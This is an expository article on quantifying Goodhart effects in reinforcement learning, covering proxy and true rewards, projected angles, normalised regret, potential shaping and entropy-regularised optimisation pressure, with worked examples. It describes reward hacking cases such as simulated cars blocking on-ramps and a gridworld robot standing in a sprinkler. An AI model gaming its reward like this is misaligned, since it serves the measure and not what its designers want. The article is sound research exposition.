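# Measuring Goodhart effects by where a proxy-trained policy falls between the worst and best true return

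## Proxy rewards, true rewards and what Goodhart's law predicts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that scores each of the agent's actions. Designers rarely manage to write a formula that captures everything they want, so in practice they train the agent on a stand-in called a proxy, and behaviour that scores well on the proxy can be poor or even disastrous for their real purpose. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the effect as how far the agent's performance on what the designer really wanted has dropped from its peak by the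 time training has pushed the proxy as high as it will go. The paper measures this drop on a scale from the worst to the best performance that any behaviour could achieve in the same environment.

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that sequence is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Because the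 sequence depends partly on chance, the measure of a policy is its expected return, J(π), the average return over all the sequences it might produce.

An environment can have several reward functions. The true reward, R0, represents what the designer wants, and the agent trains on a proxy reward, R1. Every policy therefore has a true return, J0, and a proxy return, J1, but training optimizes only J1.

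*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones. The designer wants short commutes, so the true reward is negative total commute time. Average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy with ordinary drivers, because people get home sooner when traffic moves faster. But autonomous cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average by keeping the highway clear while the cars on the ramps stood still.

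### A rise, then a fall

The phrase "ceases to be a good measure" is too loose to test, so Karwowski and colleagues read Goodhart's law as a claim about a curve. The curve plots the trained policy's true return against optimisation pressure, which runs from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (the policy that is best for the proxy). Goodhart's law then predicts that the curve rises to a peak short of full pressure and then falls. The prediction fails if the curve rises all the way, falls from the start or stays flat.

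Researchers had seen such curves before anyone explained them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured them in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large "gold" reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. They then tracked the gold score as the language model moved away from its starting point. They measured this distance, d, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n sampling, where the system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(α − βd), with α and β fitted to each proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 before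 checking it at n = 60,000, so it was an advance prediction. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

The rise in true return now has a fairly good theory. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models a proxy built from M pairwise comparisons and a policy that may diverge from its starting point by at most K. The achievable gain is of order √min(log M, K), so it grows like √K until K reaches roughly log M and then stops growing. Because this is only an upper limit, true return may either plateau or collapse after that, depending on the proxy.

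In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove theorems about both the rise and the fall in true return. However little information about the true reward the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit beats the best uninformed policy if the optimisation is mild enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. When a very capable agent fully optimises a proxy with too little information, the outcome falls below their safety threshold. The first result shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that any given proxy is suitable. The second assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, an assumption they only partly relax. The theory therefore makes a rise and fall plausible, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

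### Disappointment, bad proxies and hackable proxies

Several things that go by the name of Goodhart's law do not involve a rise and fall at all.

Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent random error, with the true value and the error both normally distributed. Picking the option with the highest proxy score partly selects for lucky errors, so its true value tends to fall short of its score. But Gao and colleagues show that its expected true value still rises with the proxy score, at a slope of Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)). If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of expected true value. Under these assumptions, more selection never lowers the true value on average, so if the average does fall as selection increases, there must be another cause.

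If R1 is −R0, optimising it lowers the true return from the first step. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it would be odd to call this reward hacking, because nobody would have picked −R0 as a proxy. They require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, such as ordinary human driving. They then define hacking as optimisation that leaves the true return below that of the base policy, whereas the Goodhart prediction measures the fall from a peak. If a policy starts at a true return of 40, climbs to 90 during training and ends at 60, it shows a Goodhart fall of 30, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this as hacking if the starting policy is the base, because the return is still higher than at the start. A run that slides from 40 to 10 without ever rising meets their threshold for hacking but lacks the initial rise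 in the Goodhart prediction.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a still weaker notion in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that, when policies can randomise, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward function gives every policy the same return. Nearly every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable, but training won't necessarily find the harmful change. In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1, and the proxy counts only the attic. Switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1, so the pair is hackable. But suppose the robot starts by cleaning each room with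 probability one half, and training changes only how often it cleans the attic. Training on the proxy then raises the true return from 1.5 to 2 without ever lowering it.

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, even if training never makes that change. Goodhart's law instead predicts the path that training takes, and general claims about such paths require a way to represent policies and rewards in the same space.

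### Return as a dot product

The occupancy measure of a policy does this. It is a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, recording how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The expected return adds up, over all steps, γᵗ times the average reward at that step. The average reward at step t is the sum over all pairs (s, a) of P(s, a at step t) · R(s, a). Swap the order of the two sums, collecting the terms for each pair, and what multiplies R(s, a) is exactly η(s, a). So

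J(π) = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a) = η · R,

the dot product of the occupancy measure with the reward function written as a vector. The environment and the policy determine η, and the reward enters only at the end, in a linear way. (Laidlaw and colleagues multiply both η and the return by 1 − γ, which turns η into a probability distribution and changes no ranking.)

For example, a robot has one state and two actions, work and wait, and γ = 0.9. The discount weights over all time steps sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the robot works with probability 0.7, its occupancy measure is (7, 3). With a true reward of 1 for working and 0 for waiting, its true return is 7 · 1 + 3 · 0 = 7.

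### The angle between two rewards

Straight-line distance is a poor way to compare reward vectors. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that R and 1,000 · R are far apart but rank all policies alike, while a tiny reward and its negative are very close together but rank all policies in opposite order. Measuring the angle between rewards avoids this problem because angles ignore length, but the plain angle can also mislead. In the robot example, the true reward is (1, 0). The proxy (1, 0.5) makes an angle of about 27 degrees with it, though both rank policies identically, by how much the robot works. The proxy (0.5, 1) makes an angle of about 63 degrees, which suggests moderate disagreement, but it ranks every policy in reverse.

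The problem comes from a component of the reward that cannot affect how policies are ranked. All occupancy measures in the example sum to 10, so adding 0.5 to the reward for both actions raises every return by 5. Subtracting each reward vector's average from its entries turns the three vectors into (0.5, −0.5), (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). The angles with the true reward are now 0 and 180 degrees, as they should be.

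With more states, the irrelevant component is called potential shaping. It assigns any number φ(s) to each state and adds to each reward the discounted expected φ of the next state minus the φ of the present one. Along any sequence of states, these additions cancel except for −φ of the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant. Karwowski and colleagues remove this component with a projection matrix, M = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A, where A has one row per state. Each row expresses the constraint that, for every occupancy measure, discounted visits to the state minus γ times the discounted flow into it equal the probability of starting there. The projected angle between R0 and R1 is the ordinary angle between MR0 and MR1. This angle is defined as long as neither reward gives all policies the same return.

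Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is 0 degrees if and only if the two order all policies identically. Optimising the proxy is then as good as optimising the true reward. At 180 degrees the order is reversed, so the best policy for the proxy is the worst for the true reward.

When a policy gives every action some probability, its occupancy measure can move in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the proxy and true rewards are 90 degrees apart, the true return does not change while the path stays straight. At smaller angles the true return rises at first, and at larger angles it falls. In large environments, two rewards drawn at random will usually be close to 90 degrees apart, so an arbitrary objective is roughly unrelated to the true reward in this sense. Optimizing it can still do harm, because the path must eventually turn.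 Whether a proxy that raises the true return at first later lowers it depends on the shape of the set of available policies.

The projected angle also differs from the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use, which gives most weight to situations that come up often under a base policy. The angle doesn't weight situations by how often they occur, so blocked on-ramps count even if no human driver ever blocks one.

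### Why raw true returns do not compare

Given J0, we can measure the Goodhart effect within one task by training on the proxy and seeing how much true return is lost. This measure does not work across tasks, as the results of Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate. Besides traffic, they trained agents to set lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic (the proxy left out political costs), dose insulin (the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin), answer as a chatbot (a small reward model stood in for a larger one) and water tomatoes in a grid (the proxy also rewarded standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered). The figures are median true returns over five runs.

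| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The true return collapsed in every row, but which collapse was worst depends on how it is measured. Glucose monitoring had the largest absolute drop, about 526,000 against 55,000 for traffic. Traffic had the largest ratio, with a return that became 25 times as negative, against about 8 times for glucose. Neither comparison means much, because differences depend on the unit and ratios depend on where zero lies. Expressing commute time in seconds instead of minutes would make the traffic loss 60 times as large. Adding 2,000 to every traffic return would raise the ratio from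 25 to nearly 200 without changing any ranking.

Gao and colleagues had the same problem with their reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. They shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. This makes their curves comparable, but it doesn't show how much further the score could have fallen. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss of return should be judged relative to the full range available to the agent, the maximum of J minus its minimum. A loss that looks tiny in absolute terms is severe if it covers nearly all of that range. Changing the reward's unit or zero point changes the true return and both ends of the range in the same way, so subtracting the minimum from the true return and dividing by the range gives a value that doesn't depend on the unit or the zero point.

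## Scoring a policy between the worst and best true return

Normalised true return places a policy π on a scale that runs from the lowest to the highest true return any policy can earn in the environment:

N(π) = (J0(π) − min J0) / (max J0 − min J0).

The worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Normalised regret is 1 − N(π) = (max J0 − J0(π)) / (max J0 − min J0), which is the policy's shortfall from the best true return as a share of the range between worst and best. Returns in the one-state robot's environment run from 0 to 10. The robot that works with probability 0.7 has a true return of 7, so its score is 0.7 and its regret is 0.3. Karwowski and colleagues put both the true and the proxy return on this scale before measuring any Goodhart effect, which lets them pool results from environments with very different rewards.

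### Finding the two ends of the scale

With finitely many states and actions, a best and a worst policy always exist. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The true return is linear in the occupancy measure, so it reaches its highest and lowest values at corners.

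There are usually too many corners to check one by one. An environment with 32 states and 4 actions has 4³² deterministic policies, about 18 billion billion. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, avoids this search. It starts with a guess at how much return the agent can collect from each state. For each action in a state, it adds the immediate reward to γ times the expected guess for the next state, then replaces the state's guess with the largest of these sums. It repeats this until the guesses barely change. In each state, the best policy takes the action with the largest sum.

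The same algorithm finds the worst policy. Flipping the sign of every reward flips the sign of every return, so the policy that earns the most under −R0 earns the least under R0. This is the minimising policy, and it takes as much competence to follow as the best one. The whole calculation has four steps:

1. Run value iteration on R0 and record the true return of the resulting policy. This is max J0.
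2. Run value iteration on −R0 and record the true return of the minimising policy. This is min J0.
3. Run value iteration on R1 and record the true return of the proxy-optimal policy.
4. Subtract min J0 from the third number and divide by max J0 − min J0.

Only step 3 uses the proxy, so you can score a half-trained policy, or one trained on a different proxy, by changing only that step.

Skalse and colleagues used this procedure in *STARC*, on random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They estimated each return by simulating 32 episodes, one from each starting state, and stopped an episode once γᵗ fell below 0.00001, which takes about 225 steps. The regret they report averages the loss under the first reward from following the second reward's best policy and the loss under the second reward from following the first's. Only the loss under the true reward measures the harm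 of training on a proxy. In environments this small, one can also get exact returns by solving linear equations, one per state. That avoids sampling noise, which can push an estimated score slightly below 0 or above 1.

If every policy earns the same true return, the formula divides zero by zero. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) sets the regret to 0 here, because no policy can lose any return. In one of Turner's examples, the agent has γ = 0 and its reward depends only on its current state, so its first reward is fixed before it acts and later rewards are discounted to zero. Skalse and colleagues also get a regret of 0, by replacing the zero denominator with 1, since the numerator is 0. But the same replacement in the formula for N(π) gives 0, the score of a worst policy, when it should give 1. It is safer to compute the regret first and subtract it from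 1, or to leave such environments out of any average.

### Changes to the reward that do not change the score

Suppose a change to the true reward turns every return J0(π) into m · J0(π) + k, where m is positive and k is the same for all policies. The best policy is still the best and the worst is still the worst. The new score is

(m · J0(π) + k − m · min J0 − k) / (m · max J0 + k − m · min J0 − k).

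The k's cancel in the subtractions and the m's cancel in the division, which leaves N(π). So the score stays the same under any change to the reward that affects returns in this way.

Multiplying every reward by m multiplies every return by m. If the process never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ) to every return. Turner proves that neither change affects normalised regret.

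Potential shaping, the component that the projected angle leaves out, also shifts every return by the same constant. As a formula, it replaces R(s, a) with

R(s, a) + γ · E[φ(s′)] − φ(s),

where φ assigns a number to each state, s′ is the next state and E denotes the average over the states that the action might lead to. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this in 1999 as a way to give hints to a learning agent. The designer assigns a high φ to promising states, and the agent gets extra reward for moving towards them.

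To see why the shift is constant, take a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the additions are

(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + (γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀφ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹φ(s_T₋₁)).

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, leaving γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀). The first term vanishes as T grows if γ is below 1 and φ is bounded (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*), and φ is always bounded when there are finitely many states. The second term depends only on the starting state, which does not depend on the policy (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022, *Calculus on MDPs*). Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return by the average φ of the starting state (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). This average is the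 constant k in the argument above, with its sign reversed.

For example, a robot starts at home and can stay where it is or move between home and a field. It earns 1 for each step it stays in the field and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. If φ is 2 at home and 4 in the field, the shaped rewards are −0.2 for staying at home, 1.6 for going out, 0.6 for staying in the field and −2.2 for going home.

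| Policy | True return | Return after shaping | Score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Go back and forth | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Go out, then toss a coin at each step in the field to decide whether to go home | 3.10 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| Go out and stay there | 9 | 7 | 1 |

Every return falls by 2, the value of φ at home. The shaped reward is 1.6 for each trip out and −2.2 for each trip home, and after discounting, a robot that goes back and forth gets the same return as one that stays at home. Bahrpeyma points out that, in general, single steps around a loop can have a positive shaping reward even though no policy gains by looping.

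#### Episodes that end

If an episode can end, the term γᵀφ(s_T) no longer vanishes, and a policy can influence it by choosing when and where to stop. The usual remedy is to set φ to 0 in every terminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward causes the same problem. Adding c is the same as shaping with φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state, including the terminal ones, where φ should be 0.

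Suppose a robot can finish a job in one step, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or idle forever for nothing. With γ = 0.9, finishing has a return of 1 and idling has a return of 0. Adding 0.5 to every reward raises the return from finishing to 1.5 and the return from idling to 5. Finishing is now the worst policy instead of the best, so its score drops from 1 to 0. The original ranking is restored if the robot is treated as staying in the terminal state forever and collecting the extra 0.5 at each step, because finishing is then worth 6 and idling 5. Many standard test environments have terminal states, so a researcher who wants the scale to start at 0 should subtract the minimum from the returns, as the formula does, rather than change the rewards.

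#### A fixed policy and a training run

These results are about the score of a given policy. Shaping the proxy leaves the proxy-optimal policy unchanged, but it can change how quickly training reaches that policy. For a simple learner that keeps a table of value estimates, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent with shaped rewards to cross a 25-by-25 grid. It converged fast when its initial estimates were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps. So agents trained on proxies that differ only by shaping will have the same score once training converges, but may have different scores if training stops early.

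#### The score depends only on the ranking of policies

Skalse and colleagues use a theorem in *STARC* that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The changes are positive rescaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. None of them affects the score, so two true rewards that rank all policies identically give every policy the same score.

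The ranking of policies determines distances, unlike most rankings, because it includes policies that randomise. Suppose a one-state robot has three actions with rewards of 0, 1 and 4, and a second reward function assigns them 0, 1 and 2. Always taking the middle action scores 0.25 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The two reward functions rank the three actions in the same order, but they don't rank all policies in the same order. Under the first, a coin toss between the worst and best actions is better than always taking the middle one, while under the second the two are equally good.

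### Why dividing by the best return is not enough

Simpler measures do not require the minimising policy. Absolute regret, max J0 − J0(π), is the simplest, but it depends on the unit of reward. Relative regret, (max J0 − J0(π)) / max J0, removes this dependence by dividing by the best return, but, as Turner notes, adding a constant to the reward changes it.

Suppose the best possible return is 10, the worst is −10 and a policy earns 4. Its relative regret is 6/10, or 0.6. Here is what happens if an added constant shifts every return by the same amount:

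| Shift in every return | Best return | Policy's return | Relative regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| +100 | 110 | 104 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| −10 | 0 | −6 | undefined | 0.30 |
| −12 | −2 | −8 | −3.00 | 0.30 |

The policy is equally good in every row, but its relative regret can be small, undefined or negative. If the worst possible return is 0, as for the robot in the field before shaping, relative and normalised regret are the same. Otherwise relative regret depends on an arbitrary zero point.

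### Proportional regret and the negated reward

Turner calls the measure proportional regret and uses it to study designers who are unsure what the true reward is. Proportional regret differs from normalised regret only in using returns from one given starting state and multiplying them by 1 − γ. The multiplication extends the definition to the limiting case γ = 1, where only long-run average reward counts.

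Turner proves that negating the reward turns a regret of r into 1 − r, provided the range is not zero. Negation swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy's distance from the top becomes its distance from the bottom. In the example above, the policy with a return of 4 has a return of −4 under the negated reward, and its regret goes from 0.3 to (10 + 4)/20 = 0.7.

Since r and 1 − r cannot both be below one half, no policy can have regret below one half under both a reward and its negation. Turner calls this a no-free-lunch theorem. It applies whenever the designer's list of candidate rewards includes some R and either −R or a positive multiple of −R plus a constant. It therefore applies when the designer knows only that the reward in each state lies between two bounds, as long as the agent has any meaningful choice to make. In Turner's illustration, there are two states and the true reward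 function rewards being in one of them, but the agent doesn't know which. With γ = 1, the best it can do is alternate, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state is rewarded.

The theorem also helps to interpret a score of 0.5. For any policy, the average of its scores under R and −R is exactly 0.5. A designer who thought R and −R equally likely would therefore expect 0.5 from every policy and have no basis for choosing among them. Choosing actions at random need not score 0.5 under a particular reward. If it scores 0.8 under R, it scores 0.2 under −R.

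The bound of one half assumes that the agent never learns the true reward. Turner also considers supervisors who can install the truly optimal policy after t steps. If the agent has stayed in states from which it can certainly return to its starting point within k steps, its normalized regret is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ, whatever the true reward. With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, that is about 0.14. Absolute regret has no such bound that holds for all rewards, because multiplying the reward by 1,000 also multiplies the regret by 1,000. Turner admits that assuming supervisors can install any policy is optimistic.

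### Why the range is a better yardstick than the size of the reward

Like dividing by the range, dividing the loss by the length of the reward vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) would remove the unit of measurement. Skalse and colleagues argue against using the vector's length in *STARC*, because the reward vector can be very long even when the agent's choices hardly matter.

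Suppose working has two equally likely outcomes, one with a reward of 1,001 and the other with a reward of −999. The average reward is still 1, so every expected return is unchanged and the range is still 10. But the length of the reward vector is now about 1,414. A robot that never works loses all 10 points it could have earned, so its normalised regret is 1, while its loss divided by the length of the reward vector is only 0.007.

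Skalse and colleagues also prove that the range is a norm, a mathematical measure of size, once the parts of the reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies are removed. The range is zero only if the remaining reward is zero, it grows in proportion to the reward, and the range of a sum is never more than the sum of the ranges. Dividing a reward by its range therefore normalizes it just as dividing by its length would, with size measured by how much the agent's choices can change the return.

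The drawback is that the score doesn't show how far apart the worst and best true returns are. A policy with the worst possible return scores 0 whether the best return was one cent higher or a million dollars higher. When the unit of the true reward means something, as with money or commuting time, researchers should report the range alongside the score.

### How much the endpoints matter

A more serious problem is that the score depends on two extreme policies that may have little to do with the training run. Suppose again that returns can range from −10 to 10. A policy that chooses actions at random earns 6, and the proxy-optimal policy earns 4. The random policy then scores (6 + 10)/20 = 0.80, and the proxy-optimal policy scores (4 + 10)/20 = 0.70. Training on the proxy has produced a worse policy than no training would have, but someone who saw only the 0.70 could think the training had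 gone well.

Now suppose the environment also allows one disastrous policy with a return of −990. For example, a cleaning robot could use matches left in the building to start a fire. The other two policies haven't changed, but the proxy-optimal policy now scores (4 + 990)/1,000 = 0.994 and the random policy scores 0.996, so the gap between them has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.002. An exceptionally good policy has a similar effect. If the worst return is −10 but some intricate plan would earn 990, the scores are 0.014 and 0.016.

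This is a fault if the score is meant to show whether training on the proxy was worthwhile. The possibility of a fire is irrelevant to that question, and including it in the scale hides the answer. As a measure of how close training on the proxy comes to the worst possible outcome, 0.994 is fair, since a robot that cleans badly does far less harm than one that burns down the building.

For the second question, a scale that starts from a reference policy works better:

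(J0(π) − J0(reference)) / (max J0 − J0(reference)).

The reference policy scores 0, the best policy scores 1 and anything worse than the reference gets a negative score. This scale is also unaffected by rescaling, added constants and potential shaping, because these changes cancel in any ratio of differences between returns. Invariance is therefore no reason to prefer one pair of anchors to another. With the random policy as the reference, the example gives:

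| Range of possible returns | Random policy, worst-to-best scale | Proxy-optimal policy, worst-to-best scale | Proxy-optimal policy, random-to-best scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| −990 to 10 | 0.996 | 0.994 | −0.50 |
| −10 to 990 | 0.016 | 0.014 | −0.002 |

The disastrous policy no longer affects the score, though the exceptionally good one still does. A negative score also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' criterion for reward hacking, which is a true return below that of a base policy. We can put their results on this scale if we treat the policy trained on the true reward as the best one, though it may not quite be. The proxy-trained policies then score about −41 in traffic control, −18 in glucose monitoring, −1.8 in pandemic mitigation and −1.3 in the tomato gridworld. These scores let us rank losses that could not be compared in their original units.

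But the scale has no lower limit, and its values depend heavily on how good the reference is. The traffic figure is so extreme partly because the base policy was already fairly good. Training on the true reward improved its return by only 1,350, and the scale uses that improvement as its unit. An average over many environments could therefore reflect just a few where the reference was nearly optimal. The scale also loses the symmetry under negation, so Turner's bound of one half no longer holds.

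Another weakness of a random reference is that its return depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the one-state robot can work or wait, choosing at random earns 5. A policy that works with probability 0.4 earns 4, so it scores (4 − 5)/(10 − 5) = −0.2. If the designer instead lists three ways of waiting that all have the same effect, choosing at random among the four actions earns only 2.5, and the same policy scores (4 − 2.5)/(10 − 2.5) = 0.2. The policy has gone from worse than random to better than random, although its behaviour has not changed. The best and worst returns are the same with either list.

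The worst-to-best scale is better for comparisons across many environments because it is bounded and doesn't depend on an arbitrary reference. Its main weakness is easy to fix by also reporting the reference policy's score on the same scale, N(reference). The score relative to the reference is then (N(π) − N(reference)) / (1 − N(reference)). In the first row of the table, this is (0.70 − 0.80)/0.20 = −0.50. If the reference is random behaviour, a graph of true return against optimisation pressure already shows its score at zero pressure.

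## Tracing the score as the proxy is optimised harder

The score N(π) describes a single policy. To test Goodhart's law, we need to plot the scores of a family of policies, from one that ignores the proxy to one that maximises it, against optimisation pressure. Karwowski and colleagues produce such a family by making the agent's choices partly random and then reducing the randomness. They solve a separate problem by value iteration for each level of randomness, rather than saving checkpoints from a single training run, so pressure on their curves is not the same as training time.

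### Two ways to make an agent partly random

They use two methods, each with a positive regularisation strength α. A larger α makes the agent behave more randomly.

Maximal causal entropy pays the agent for being unpredictable. The entropy of the agent's choice in a state is H = −Σ p log p, where the p's are the probabilities of its actions. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log n if it picks among n actions with equal probability. Instead of the proxy reward alone, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

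R1(s, a) + α · H(π(s)).

"Causal" means that the entropy of each choice depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy of the whole sequence of states and actions would also include randomness in the environment, so an agent rewarded for it would seek out actions with unpredictable outcomes.

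The algorithm that finds this policy is soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum over actions in ordinary value iteration with a smooth approximation:

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) = R1(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)].

The agent then takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

The other method, Boltzmann rationality, adds randomness only after planning. Ordinary value iteration first computes Q\*(s, a), the proxy return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The agent then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/α).

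In a task with just one choice, the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy methods give the same policy. Nothing comes afterwards, so Q and Q\* both equal the reward, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that the Boltzmann probabilities are the only ones that maximise expected reward plus α times entropy. In longer tasks the methods differ, because a maximal causal entropy agent takes its own later randomness into account when it plans, while a Boltzmann agent plans as if its later choices will all be optimal, even though they are random too.

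Suppose a robot must choose between a safe job that earns 0.7 and a narrow path. The path has ten steps, each with a right and a wrong action, and earns 1 if all ten actions are right and 0 otherwise. On the safe job, or after a mistake, the robot still makes its remaining choices, but they have no effect. Rewards are not discounted. A robot that tosses a coin for every choice earns 0.35 on average, almost all of it from the safe job. At α = 1, the Boltzmann robot chooses the path 57% of the time, because the path is worth 1 to an agent that makes no mistakes. It then completes the path on only 4% of its attempts, so its average return drops to 0.32. The maximal causal entropy robot chooses the safe job 67% of the time and earns 0.47.

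This bears on a claim that Karwowski and colleagues make for both methods, that the return being optimised rises with the pressure. Pitis proves that it never falls under maximal causal entropy if γ is below 1. The proof is short. Let π be the best policy at a regularisation strength α and π′ the best at a larger strength α′, and write H for the expected discounted entropy of a whole policy. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own strength:

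J1(π) + αH(π) ≥ J1(π′) + αH(π′),
J1(π′) + α′H(π′) ≥ J1(π) + α′H(π).

Adding the two inequalities gives (α′ − α)(H(π′) − H(π)) ≥ 0, so the policy under less pressure has at least as much entropy. The first inequality then gives J1(π) − J1(π′) ≥ α(H(π′) − H(π)) ≥ 0.

The narrow path example shows that the claim can fail for Boltzmann policies, because the robot lost return as the pressure rose even though it was optimising the true reward. A dip in the middle of a Boltzmann curve therefore does not prove that the proxy is bad, and it is worth plotting the proxy return alongside the true return. The choice of method seems to matter little in practice. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, it made no significant difference to how often true return fell.

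### From regularisation strength to pressure

Regularisation strength runs from 0 to infinity, and in the wrong direction for a graph of increasing optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues therefore define optimisation pressure as

λ = e^(−α).

λ approaches 0 as α grows without limit, where the entropy bonus dominates the reward, and approaches 1 as α shrinks to 0, where the agent maximises the proxy.

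Zero pressure usually means choosing uniformly at random, but under maximal causal entropy, episodes that end can change this. Suppose an agent can stop or continue at each step, with γ = 0.9, and earns no more entropy once it has stopped. When entropy swamps the reward, the agent continues about 83% of the time so that it can keep earning entropy. Treating the agent as still choosing among its actions after the episode ends fixes this, as it does for constants added to the reward, and the agent then stops or continues with equal probability.

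Pressure in this sense is closely related to the horizontal axis that Gao and colleagues used for language models, which was based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. For a choice among n actions with entropy H, the divergence from uniformly random choice is log n − H, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising divergence from random behaviour. Language model training often includes a penalty of the same form, but for divergence from a pretrained model. The curves may still not carry over to language models. A commenter on the summary that Karwowski and colleagues posted online thought that reinforcement learning on language models was probably very unlike value iteration in a small environment.

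### A choice among three actions

The smallest interesting example has one choice and three actions.

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 |

The proxy correctly scores C much higher than B, but it scores A slightly higher than C, even though A has the lowest true reward. The true rewards run from 0 to 1, so the expected true reward equals the normalised true return.

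The projected angle is the angle between the two reward functions after subtracting each one's average from its entries. The proxy becomes (0.367, −0.633, 0.267) and the true reward (−0.367, −0.267, 0.633). Their dot product is 0.203 and each has a squared length of 0.607, so the cosine of the angle is 0.203/0.607, or about 0.34. With a single choice, this is also the correlation between the two rewards over the three actions. The angle is about 70 degrees, less than 90, so the true return should rise at first.

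With one choice the two methods coincide, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to exp(1/α), 1 and exp(0.9/α). At α = 0.5, these weights are 7.39, 1 and 6.05, which sum to 14.44. The true score is (0 × 7.39 + 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 6.05)/14.44, or 0.43. The same calculation at other strengths gives the whole curve:

| α | Pressure λ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
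| infinite | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
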